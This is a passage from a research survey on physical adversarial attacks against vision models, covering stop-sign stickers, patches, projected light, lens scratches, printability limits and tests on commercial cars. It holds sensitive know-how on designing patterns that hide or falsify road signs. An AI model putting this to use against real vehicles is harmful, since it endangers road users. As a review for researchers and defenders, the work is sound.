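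Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) write in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that the background can significantly influence the output of detectors that process the whole scene in a single step. Cropping also makes the attack harder, because the edges of the crop shift slightly from frame to frame, which moves the pattern relative to the classifier's input, and because enlarging a small, distant sign does not restore detail the camera never recorded.

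### Brighter and darker light

The light a surface reflects equals the light falling on it multiplied by its reflectance. Suppose two neighbouring points on a sign have reflectances of 0.50 and 0.52, a difference that a faint perturbation might produce. Under 1,000 units of light, they reflect 500 and 520. Under half as much light, they reflect 250 and 260, so the difference halves but the second point is still 4% brighter. A camera that doubles its gain records 500 and 520 again.

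Dim light makes noise larger relative to the pattern. Light arrives in separate photons, and when a pixel collects N of them on average, the count varies by about √N. With 10,000 photons, it varies by about 100, so a 4% difference (400 photons) is four times as large as the noise. With 100 photons, the count varies by about 10, and a 4% difference is only 4 photons. Raising the gain multiplies both the difference and the noise, so the picture looks bright again but the faint pattern is still lost among random variations. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs the image more if the car is moving.

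These calculations suggest that a change in brightness alone should do little to weaken an attack in good light, and Kurakin and colleagues found the same. Besides photographing printed pages, they made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures at ε = 16 and applied one artificial change at a time to the image files. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class examples.

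In a linear classifier, multiplying every pixel value by the same positive number multiplies w·(x + δ) by that number too. The image and the perturbation scale together, so the label cannot change if the classifier has no constant term.

### Shadows, glare and coloured light

Kurakin and colleagues tested only changes that affect the whole picture evenly. Outdoor light often falls unevenly, and based on the same model of the camera, this is probably worse for the attacker.

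If a tree's shadow leaves half of a sign with a quarter of the light, the differences made by the perturbation in that half also shrink to a quarter. The camera applies one gain to the whole picture, so it cannot correct both halves. With a linear tone curve and even weights, the perturbation shifts the score by 62.5% of the original amount. The edge of the shadow also adds a strong pattern that the attacker did not plan for.

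Glare is light that bounces off a shiny surface without taking on the colour of the ink. It adds to the signal instead of multiplying it. If glare adds 400 units to each of the two points above, they send back 900 and 920, and the difference falls from 4% to about 2%. Strong glare pushes both pixels to the maximum value of 255, which erases the difference, and no later correction can restore it.

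Coloured light, such as a sunset or a sodium street lamp, scales the red, green and blue values in an image by different amounts. The camera's white balance corrects this only approximately. A perturbation that raises red and lowers blue can therefore reach the classifier with those two changes in the wrong proportion.

### Ambient light and projected patterns

Some attackers project a pattern onto an object instead of printing it, and ambient light affects projected patterns very differently from printed ones. Zimmer and colleagues shone an infrared lamp through a printed film onto traffic signs. People cannot see infrared light, but many car cameras pick it up because they have no filter to block it.

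A lamp adds a fixed amount of light, P, to the ambient light, L. Where the film lets the lamp's light through, the sign is brighter by the fraction P/L, so the pattern fades as the surroundings get brighter. Zimmer and colleagues measured this on a traffic sign at 100 to 6,000 lux, the unit of illumination, and used the measurements to simulate attacks. In one simulated attack, meant to make a classifier read speed-limit signs as the lowest limit, the success rate fell from 96.1% at 10 lux to about 41% at 4,000 lux. In real tests, a 5-watt lamp worked up to about 300 lux, and they needed a 12-watt lamp to reach 1,100 lux.

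Brighter daylight does not have this effect on a printed pattern, because the ink reflects a fixed fraction of whatever light arrives. More light helps the pattern slightly by reducing noise relative to the signal. Findings about how light affects projected attacks therefore mostly don't apply to stickers or posters, and vice versa.

### Fine patterns disappear with distance

A camera farther from a sign captures it in fewer pixels, and each pixel averages over a larger area of the sign. Suppose a perturbation alternately raises and lowers pixels by 8 levels in a checkerboard pattern. At half the resolution, each new pixel averages a 2 × 2 block of old ones, two raised by 8 and two lowered by 8, so the average change is zero and the perturbation disappears.

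Larger squares survive, but the survival of medium-sized ones depends on alignment. The table shows what remains of three checkerboards at half resolution, first when the new pixels line up with the squares and then when the pattern is shifted one original pixel sideways and one down.

| Size of each square | Original change | Half resolution, aligned | Half resolution, moved by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
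| 1 pixel | ±8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 pixels | ±8 | ±8 | 0 |
| 16 pixels | ±8 | ±8 | ±8 on 77% of pixels, 0 on the rest |

All three checkerboards change every value by 8 levels, so they have the same L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Whether a perturbation survives being seen from further away depends on how its changes are arranged, which none of these norms measures.

Blur has a similar effect without changing the resolution, because it mixes each pixel with its neighbours. JPEG compression stores the finest detail in each small block least precisely. In the artificial tests by Kurakin and colleagues, blur, noise and JPEG compression each undid more adversarial examples than changes in brightness or contrast did, and they could undo 80–90% of those made by the iterative methods. The fast method's coarser changes again survived most often. None of the artificial changes undid every adversarial example.

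The damage from noise is harder to explain, because random changes mostly cancel out in a linear classifier. It fits the explanation Kurakin and colleagues gave for their results with photographs, that iterative methods find delicate combinations of changes, which noise could disturb. A linear classifier has no such combinations, because each pixel contributes to its output independently.

### What a coarser pattern costs

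An attacker can avoid fine detail by changing all the pixels in a block by the same amount, but this loses much of the benefit of following the gradient. If the gradient in a 4 × 4 block has the same size at every pixel and a random sign, setting each pixel separately makes all 16 effects add up. With a uniform change, the positive and negative effects partly cancel, leaving about 3.1 on average. The attacker then needs changes about five times as large to get the same effect. Gradients at neighbouring pixels are not entirely random, so the real increase may be smaller.

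Combined with the factor of 20 for the background, this would raise the change an attack needs from 1 level per value in an image file to about 100 levels per value on a small object. Both factors rest on simplifying assumptions, but they illustrate how the effects of separate obstacles multiply.

The problem is extreme for aerial cameras. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed patterns for vehicle roofs. Each pattern was 2 metres wide and 256 pixels across, but each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of the scene, so the camera recorded the pattern as only about 36 pixels across and merged roughly 50 of the design's pixels into each one. The researchers blurred the patterns accordingly while designing them, so that the attack could not depend on detail the camera would lose.

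Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tested coarser patterns made of irregular patches of uniform colour, which were meant to stop a detector from finding people. They showed the patterns on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 metres.

The coarser patterns mostly worked better than a standard one, and all the patterns tended to weaken with distance. The researchers attributed large exceptions at some distances to factors such as ambient light and losses in the camera. Patterns with fewer than about 1,000 patches of colour were too coarse to work even as digital files.

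Angle seems to matter less than distance in some tests. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) photographed printed traffic signs and found that attacks succeeded about as often from different angles, but less often from further away. The signs were printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones, so each test distance corresponds to a greater distance from a full-size sign.

### Colours a printer cannot make

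An attack on an image file can use any of the roughly 16.8 million combinations of red, green and blue, but a printer can reproduce only a limited range of colours, called its gamut, which depends on its inks and the paper. The printer replaces a colour outside the gamut with one near the gamut's edge. If the original and perturbed colours are both outside the gamut, the printer may print them as the same colour, erasing the perturbation.

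Sharif and co-authors, who printed adversarial patterns on eyeglass frames in 2016, introduced a measure that discourages such colours. Eykholt and colleagues give the formula for this non-printability score as

NPS = Σ over colours p̂ in the pattern of ( Π over printable colours p′ of |p̂ − p′| )

For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together the distances between that colour and every printable colour. If the colour matches a printable colour, that distance is zero, so the product is zero.

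Suppose a printer can make only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A pattern colour of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0, and a colour of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. An attacker adds the score to the quantity the attack minimises, which pulls the pattern towards printable colours. The score also depends on the number of printable colours listed, so scores from different lists are not comparable.

Researchers have usually taken the list from a fixed reference palette instead of measuring their own printer. Shrestha and colleagues measured theirs by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it and comparing each result with the requested colour. The median error was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale of perceived colour difference on which about 1 is barely noticeable. Average chroma, or colourfulness, fell by about 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7.

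The measurement shows large errors in absolute colour, but a perturbation depends on differences between colours. If a printer made every colour slightly too dark by the same amount, those differences would not change. An evenly spaced chart of 216 colours has six settings each for red, green and blue, about 51 levels apart, so it is too coarse to show how printing affects a difference of 8 levels.

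Limiting the attack to the colours on the chart did not always weaken it either. Shrestha and colleagues used simulated aerial pictures to compare patterns in the printer's measured colours with patterns in an idealised palette. The measured colours made the attack stronger on three of six conventional models that outline objects in a scene, and weaker on two of four detectors. They then put printed patterns on toy vehicles and recorded no successes, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate predicted from the simulation. It could only exclude rates above 13.3%.

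### Ballots under a scanner

A flatbed or document scanner removes many of the difficulties that a camera creates for an attacker. It supplies its own light, keeps the distance fixed and captures the page straight on. An attacker who prints the page also controls the background. The main remaining difficulty is the damage that printing and scanning do to the perturbation.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested this on 500 images of unmarked ballot bubbles, altered so that a classifier would no longer read them as blank. It lists three ways printing and scanning destroyed part of the perturbation. The printer imitated intermediate shades with patterns of dots (dithering), the scanned page was slightly misaligned, and the range of light and dark values changed.

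At ε = 16/255, which the researchers judged invisible in print, an SVM (a simple linear-style classifier) and a transformer called CaiT were still very vulnerable. ResNet-20 and Twins made some errors. VGG-16 had been highly vulnerable to the digital files but was not especially vulnerable to the printed versions. For some classifiers, a larger ε did not always make the attack more effective.

Printing and scanning can defeat a whole-image perturbation, but whether they do depends heavily on the classifier. The attack on the ballots did not account for the printer or the scanner. A program also cleaned up the scanned image before classification, and the researchers expected that an attack designed with that program in mind could do better.

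### Two photographs of the same scene

A camera records slightly different pixel values even when nothing in front of it changes. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds with a smartphone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. On average, 78% of the pixels differed between consecutive pictures, with about 90% differing for the stereo camera and about 72% for the dashboard camera.

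These percentages count every difference, even those of a single level. The largest change in each pair averaged 75 levels, but the average L2 distance, 8,264 on the 0-to-255 scale, gives a better idea of a typical difference. Spread over the 6.2 million values of a full-HD picture, it would be a root-mean-square difference of about 3.3 levels, and less in a larger picture. That is about the size of a small adversarial perturbation. Like other random noise, though, these variations should affect a classifier's score far less than a deliberate change of the same size.

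Rounding to 8 bits adds a further error of up to half an intensity level. This matters mostly for perturbations that glare, shadow or blur has already reduced to less than one level.

Biton and colleagues also tested the same patterns as digital files and as printed stickers. Averaged over two detectors and five objects, the digital patterns reduced confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, while the stickers reduced it only to 0.90. The researchers used a professional printer that costs about $35,000 and kept the camera half a metre from the object. Printing and capture are the likely causes of the stickers' weaker effect, since the camera was too close for distance to explain it. On average, 99% of the pixels in the photographed stickers differed from those in the digital patterns.

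Cameras also differ in how they estimate missing colours, remove noise, sharpen edges and adjust tone. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which such differences strongly affected whether an attack remained stable. Coarse patterns may be less sensitive to them. Zimmer and colleagues built their infrared patterns from squares 14 pixels wide, and nine out of ten still worked with a second camera.

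### Which obstacles have the most evidence

The loss of fine detail is the best-supported explanation. The checkerboard calculation shows how it happens, and the artificial tests by Kurakin and colleagues isolated the effect of blur. Tests at different distances are mostly consistent with it, with exceptions such as the coarse stop-sign pattern in 2017 that worked better from further away.

In several experiments, attacks weakened after the images were printed and photographed, even though distance and angle stayed nearly constant. These experiments rarely separated the printer's effect from the camera's. In the ballot tests, some classifiers remained vulnerable after both printing and capture. The limited range of printable colours is well measured, but its effect on attacks is mixed.

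The evidence that lighting undoes adversarial perturbations is weaker than its inclusion in most lists of physical obstacles suggests. In the one controlled test, changes in brightness did little to undo the perturbations, but the test left out shadows, glare and coloured light.

The effect of the background is the hardest to rank. An attacker who alters only a sign cannot change what is behind it, but none of these experiments measured how much this weakens the attack when the picture comes from a camera. The digital tests involve no camera. In the 2017 drive-by test, the researchers cut out the printed signs, which would have removed any changes around them, but distance, print quality and camera angle also differed from the digital setting, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the background.

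The factor of 20 is calculated by assuming evenly spread weights, and no one has tested it directly. It could be tested by printing the same picture twice with the same ε, once with changes everywhere and once with changes only on the object, and photographing both prints under the same conditions.

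## 2017 onward: Changes confined to the object

Most of the later attacks that worked through a camera still used a network's gradient to choose their changes. Each lacked at least one feature of the classic attacks: control of the background, changes too faint to notice, or a single fixed view. Their results therefore help test whether the four obstacles that Eykholt and colleagues listed explain why faint changes to a whole picture fail. If they do, attacks designed around those obstacles should succeed more often.

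### Printed eyeglass frames

In 2016, Sharif and co-authors attacked face-recognition systems by printing adversarial patterns on eyeglass frames. The frames cover very little of the face and leave the background unchanged, but the pattern can be bold because brightly coloured glasses don't look unusual. Glasses also sit in nearly the same place on the face in every picture, which keeps the pattern aligned with the facial features.

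The attack still relied on a steady view. Eykholt and colleagues describe the test conditions as relatively stable, with little variation in pose, distance, angle or lighting. Those conditions might hold at a door where people stop and face the camera, but a camera in a moving car records a sign from a different position in every frame.

### Averaging over many views

In 2017, Athalye and co-authors introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), a method for dealing with changing views. Instead of lowering the loss for the chosen wrong label t on a single image, the attacker lowers the average loss over many altered versions of it:

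minimise the average of J(T(x + δ), t) over randomly chosen transformations T

Each T imitates a change that can occur between the object and the classifier, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. For a solid object, δ is a change to its surface colours. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) describes how the search works in that case. A program picks a set of viewing conditions, renders the object under each one, and adjusts the surface so that the rendered pictures stay close to the originals but are likely to be mislabelled.

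Averaging over views from different distances favours coarser patterns, because fine detail disappears in the more distant ones. As a result, the attacker usually has to make larger changes.

Athalye's team 3D-printed small objects that classifiers kept mislabelling from different angles. According to Lu and colleagues, the patterns on the objects were visible and the camera stayed at a roughly fixed distance. Eykholt and colleagues add that Athalye's team used only computer-generated transformations, which can miss subtle physical effects.

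Few of the standard attacks accounted for the effects of a camera. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list 50 classical methods and mark only EOT and the basic iterative method as physical. The list is a rough guide because it concentrates on digital methods. It also marks the fast gradient sign method as non-physical, although that method's images survived printing best in 2016.

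### Patches that replace part of the picture

The adversarial patch, which Brown and co-authors introduced in 2017, makes no attempt to be faint. The attacker covers one region of the picture with a new pattern p:

altered image = (1 − M)·x + M·p

M is a mask, a grid with 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. Any value under the patch can change by the full range, so an L∞ budget does not apply, and the main limit is the patch's size. The attacker designs one patch to work across many pictures, as with a universal perturbation, so does not need to know the scene in which it will appear.

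A linear classifier with even weights gives a rough estimate of a patch's effect. A patch that covers 5% of the picture and changes each value there by 128 levels shifts the score as much as changing every value in the picture by 6.4 levels. Building the patch from uniform 4 × 4 blocks, which made an attack about five times weaker in the earlier calculation, reduces this to about 1.3 levels. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack on ImageNet files needed an average change of about one level, so a patch of this size could plausibly work without fine detail.

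But people can see such a patch. *The Outline of Deception* points out that patches on traffic signs usually cover the number or arrow that drivers look at, but must stay in place unnoticed for a long time. Its own patch follows the edge of the sign instead.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues combined a mask, an average over views and a penalty for colours that a printer cannot make:

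minimise λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + average of J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t)

The mask M confines the perturbation to the sign, or to sticker-shaped areas on it. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign, and Tᵢ rotates or resizes the perturbation to match the sign in that picture. The pictures included real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, as well as computer-altered ones. NPS is the non-printability score, and λ sets the weight on keeping the perturbation small.

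The researchers first searched over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which favours a few concentrated changes, to find where the classifier was most sensitive. They then placed the mask over those areas and used the L2 norm to compute the final perturbation.

The researchers trained two small road-sign classifiers as targets for their attacks. One covered 17 common US signs and was 91% accurate. The other covered German signs, with US stop signs in place of German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The researchers tried to make the classifiers mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. In the stationary tests, they photographed each road sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by tests, they started filming about 250 feet away, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

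They also put stickers on a microwave and a coffee mug to fool Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier from the 2016 printing experiment. The table gives the share of pictures that received the attacker's chosen label.

| Altered object | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, graffiti-style stickers | US signs | 66.7% | – |
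| Stop sign, abstract art stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, abstract art stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |
| Right-turn sign, poster with altered arrow | US signs | 73.3% | – |
| Microwave, one sticker | Inception v3 | 90% | – |
| Coffee mug, sticker | Inception v3 | 71.4% | – |

With 15 positions per road sign, one picture changes the success rate by nearly seven percentage points. The art stickers had a 100% success rate, but some of the margins were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

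The sticker attacks on stop signs failed in eight stationary pictures, all taken from 15 feet or closer. This fits the explanation that distance mainly destroys fine detail, since large black and white shapes lose little detail when a sign looks smaller.

The full poster was the closest of these attacks to the printed pages of 2016. It subtly changed the whole sign, making it look faded, but it left the background unchanged and accounted for different views. Its success shows that an attack can work without changing the background, at least when the sign fills most of the classifier's input.

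The sign filled most of the input because the researchers cropped every picture by hand. They had full access to the classifiers' weights. They did not explicitly control the ambient light, which ranged from indoor to outdoor. They later repeated the test of the art stickers with pseudo-random crops that kept at least most of the sign in view. Targeted success then averaged 70% on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. When any wrong label counted as a success, the figures were 90% and 100%.

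### Why a detector is harder to fool than a classifier

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, who had run that July's drive-by test, argued that the sticker results did not show a threat to cars. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both detectors found every altered sign in the pictures, and they found altered signs in the videos about as well as real ones.

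They objected mainly to the cropping. Cutting a sign out along its edges and resizing it to a standard square makes near and distant signs look much the same, apart from lost detail. The resizing also removes much of the slant caused by viewing a sign at an angle. They argued that photographing the signs from many positions had therefore not really tested whether the attack still worked when scale and angle changed.

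A detector has to locate the sign in the image, and the boxes it draws are imprecise. Researchers score a box by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A common standard accepts scores of at least 0.5. A box of the right size reaches 0.5 even if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, so an adversarial pattern has to work in many positions within the box.

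The sticker study's classifiers also took lower-resolution images, at 32 × 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction drew on at least 64 × 64. Lu and colleagues suggested that fooling a low-resolution classifier might require changing fewer pixels. They said that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

Their test also had a weakness. Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers to fool two particular classifiers, but the test used detectors, which were entirely different networks. Adversarial examples often fail to transfer between networks even when the images are supplied as digital files, so the result doesn't show whether the stickers failed because of how detectors work or because nobody had designed them for these detectors.

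### Detectors fooled by large changes

In December 2017, three of the same researchers attacked Faster R-CNN directly. Lu and colleagues recorded 22 videos of approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used the frames from 12 of the videos to search for a single pattern that lowered the detector's average score for "stop sign".

Tiny changes could hide a sign from the detector in one picture, but a pattern that worked across many views had to be large and obvious. The researchers then halved the resolution of the altered pictures and enlarged them again. The detector now found the sign in all ten pictures with tiny changes, where before it had found it in none. With one of the many-view patterns, it found the sign in only 8 of 110 frames, up from 1. This is some of the most direct evidence that patterns designed for many views survive a loss of detail.

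The researchers also printed three patterns, attached them to a real stop sign and drove past. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN detected the altered signs and ordinary signs nearby.

| Pattern | Altered sign found | Ordinary sign nearby found |
|---|---|---|
| First, large changes | 65% | 58% |
| Second, large changes | 43% | 48% |
| Third, extreme changes | 37% | 74% |

Only the third pattern clearly reduced detection. The ordinary signs were smaller than the altered ones, which made them harder to find, so the comparison probably understates the effect of all three patterns.

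Detection varied greatly with the background. At close range, the detector missed a bright print of the third pattern in all seven frames taken against trees, but found it in 22 of 24 taken against the sky. Lu and colleagues suspected that the sign stood out poorly against the trees, though other conditions may also have differed between the two settings. This is a rare measurement of how the background affects an attack seen through a camera.

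Changes confined to a small part of the object mostly failed. In digital images, sticker-sized changes sometimes hid distant stop signs but not closer ones, and they never hid a face from a face detector.

Later attacks on detectors were more successful. Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method could fool a detector without any cropping. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt that method, RP2, and two later ones, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). On the models and at the distances used in the original papers, RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time, SIB 84.5% and FTE 98.7%. Physical objects can therefore fool detectors, but these attackers had access to the network they were attacking and could design the pattern for it.

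### Tests on commercial cars

A carmaker does not publish its network, so an attacker has to rely on transfer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system and reported that altered speed-limit signs fooled the system consistently in real driving.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such success extends to other cars. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They designed patterns with each of the three methods, once against YOLOv5 and once against Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars displayed stop signs and three displayed speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and network. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

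The attack failed on every run in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, it succeeded on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had fooled a commercial vehicle in its original paper but fooled none of these four. The 2019 result could therefore be correct but still be weak evidence about other cars.

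The researchers offered one explanation for the low rate. In three of the four cars, once the system detected a sign, it kept that result until the car passed the sign's position. It did so even if the researchers showed the sign for only one second and then hid it for a minute.

This makes hiding a sign much harder than making a false one appear. If a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign and an attack hides it 90% of the time, the attack will succeed on all 20 occasions only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An attacker who wants the car to register a false sign needs to succeed only once, so a 10% chance on each occasion gives an overall chance of 88%. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, which narrows the gap in practice. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results on this basis, some success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had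 full access to the network.

The stored detections cannot explain all the failures, though. The one car that did not store them resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that two attacks fooled did store them. Poor transfer probably caused many of the failures. The low speed may also have made hiding the sign harder, because a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

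### Where a patch works within a scene

A single success rate can hide large differences between camera positions. *AdvScene* measured these differences by attaching printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and photographing each object from about 300 positions. The patches covered about a fifth of each object, and the attackers used EOT to design each patch from a single view of the object.

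Overall, the patches produced the chosen wrong label in 45.3% of the photographs. The rate depended heavily on where the camera was:

| Distance | Within 15° of the reference view | 15–45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

The 66.9% figure does not fit a simple rule that wider angles are worse. It may partly reflect which objects the researchers photographed from which positions, so the table is a better guide to these scenes than to patches in general.

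A common shortcut for predicting whether a printed patch will work is to warp a picture of it and paste it into a photograph of the scene. For the close, wide-angle views, this method predicted a success rate of 59.9%, but the printed patches almost never worked. *AdvScene* instead builds a 3D model of the real scene, attaches the patch to the object's surface in the model and renders the result from new positions. It predicted 0% for the same views, but overestimated success beyond 3 metres.

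The researchers also used such models to test what makes a patch work from more positions. Patches made without EOT worked almost only near the view they were designed for. Most of EOT's benefit came from geometric changes, such as rotation, perspective and scale. Preparing a patch only for blur, noise and compression, or only for lower resolution and rounding, helped very little.

This adds to the earlier evidence about fine detail. Blur is less of a problem for a patch that is already large and bold, and the main difficulty is the changing view. Penalising unprintable colours or a large L2 distance made little difference to where the patches worked.

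### Projected light

Unlike a sticker, a projector can cast a pattern on the surfaces around an object as well as on the object itself, and the attacker can switch it off without leaving a trace. However, it needs power, equipment and a suitable position, and its pattern fades in bright surroundings, as Zimmer and colleagues found with infrared light on traffic signs.

Early projector attacks were easy to see. The first used a projector with only 32 × 32 pixels to test a physical version of the one-pixel attack. Later methods projected much fainter, noise-like patterns, but designed them for one fixed camera position.

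Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, designed faint projections to fool classifiers from many viewpoints at once. They projected test patterns onto an object and photographed it from 18 viewpoints. They used the photographs to build a computer model of how the projector, surface and camera affect the picture, then used the model to find one projection that fooled several classifiers. They tested the real projection from 20 randomly chosen viewpoints and reported higher success rates than earlier projector methods.

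Faint changes can therefore survive a camera and a moving viewpoint if the attacker measures the scene beforehand. Xu and colleagues had found something similar with printed pages when they photographed their images after every step of the attack. A driver's view of a road would be much harder to measure this way because the light and surroundings keep changing.

### Changes at the camera lens

All the light in a photograph passes through the lens, so an attacker who alters the lens can physically perturb the whole image, including the background. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks that used a camera sticker, a translucent printed pattern placed on the lens. The sticker acts as a universal perturbation because it adds the same pattern to every picture. Researchers have used it against both classifiers and detectors.

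The attacker still does not control individual pixels. A camera focused on the road cannot also focus on its own lens, so marks on the lens appear as blurred shapes. The sticker also stays on the lens, where anyone who inspects the camera may find it.

He and colleagues studied small scratches, which look like ordinary wear. A bright point of light, such as a headlight, produces a streak in the picture when it shines through a scratch. They targeted networks that estimate how far away objects are, so the results do not show that scratches can change a classifier's label. In tests on recorded driving scenes, the streaks made vehicles seem up to 32% closer or 36% further away. Physical tests with scratched glass and acrylic covers also produced substantial errors.

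To make the scratch, the attacker needs to be alone with the camera for about as long as a routine parking stop, service or inspection. They also need approximate details of the camera, such as its focal length and aperture, and a network similar to the one under attack to design the scratch on. Each scratch affects only one vehicle, whereas a sticker on a road sign can affect every car that passes. An attacker with that much access could also cover or break the lens, so the main advantage of a scratch is that an inspector may mistake it for ordinary damage.

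## 2018 onward: Whether a small distance means what it was taken to mean

A limit on perturbation distance rests on two assumptions: that an image close to the original looks the same to people, and that an attacker needs it to look the same. From 2018, researchers tested the first assumption by showing people altered images. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real attackers who needed the image to look unchanged.

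"Looks the same" can mean that people cannot tell two images apart, or only that they see the same thing in both. People may notice that a copy of a panda photograph is brighter than the original but still see a panda in both.

### Brighter and shifted pictures

Adding 20 levels to every value in a 224 × 224 colour image makes it brighter. The L2 distance from the original is √150,528 × 20/255, or about 30, ignoring values that reach the maximum. Moving every value up or down by 8 levels, as in the earlier worked example, gives a distance of only about 12. The brighter image is also outside an L∞ limit of 8/255, but it clearly shows the same scene.

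Hardly anyone would notice if a picture were shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift gives each pixel its neighbour's old value. If neighbouring values typically differ by 20 levels, the L2 distance is again about 30. If any white pixel lands on a black one, the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, describe two small pictures from earlier work, one of a dog and one of a horse. Rotating and shifting each picture slightly changed at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ distance at least 0.87 out of 1. The animals were still easy to recognise, but a classifier labelled the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. A limit on Lp distance would have excluded both altered pictures from a test.

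These examples show that two images can look alike and still be far apart, but not whether two images that are close together always look alike.

### Digits that people misread

To find out, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people in the United States to label small images, choosing from ten options each time. Each person saw 25 images from one of three groups:

- unaltered images
- images altered to fool a classifier but not people
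- images altered to fool both, at a similar distance from the originals

Different people labelled each group of images. If some people called an image a 3 and others called its altered version an 8, the two versions could not look alike. The classifiers were two networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist adversarial examples. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

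| Norm and dataset | Distance | Unaltered | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.9% of pixels (classifier only), 4.5% (both) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the most striking result, which concerns L0, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible. The edits changed an average of about 35 of the 784 pixels (4.48%), enough to add or remove part of a stroke. People labelled the edited digits correctly only 3% of the time, and were nearly as confident as people who saw the originals. The saliency-map attack changed slightly more pixels but left the digits readable.

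This matters for defenders as well as attackers. If the perturbation limit is large enough to turn a 3 into a convincing 8, a classifier that returns "8" has not made a mistake, and a defender who trains it to keep answering "3" is training it to label the image differently than people would.

The L2 and L∞ results are weaker evidence against the limits in common use. On these small images, an L2 distance of 6 is a root-mean-square change of about 28 levels per value, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25 levels. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) used smaller limits for the same dataset, 1 for L2 and 8 levels for L∞. Sharif and colleagues had found no established L2 limit, and they acknowledged that smaller changes might not fool people. They also stressed that published adversarial examples could still be imperceptible, because their study tested what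 a limit permits rather than what existing attacks produce.

### The point at which people notice

People usually notice that a picture has changed long before they mistake its contents. Sen and colleagues therefore measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can see. If human vision followed an Lp norm, every just-noticeable version of a picture would be the same distance from the original in that norm.

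They found a way to test every value of p at once. The test uses two perturbations that change the same number of values, each changing all of its values by a single amount. By the formula from the earlier worked example, their norms are equal only if the two amounts are equal, whatever p is. If people notice one perturbation at a smaller amount than the other, no Lp norm can describe what people see.

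The researchers showed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat to 68 people online. Each press of an arrow key made a hidden change one step stronger, and participants stopped when they first noticed it. The researchers analyzed the results of the 42 people who passed all four attention checks.

On the cat, half of the participants had noticed a change to 288 red values by 62 levels when the values were scattered at random, and by 37 levels when they were around the eyes. On the panda, changing the red value of 288 scattered pixels became noticeable at a median of 57.5 levels, compared with 31 for changing all three colour values of 96 pixels. Each comparison involved the same number of changed values, so no choice of p can explain the differences.

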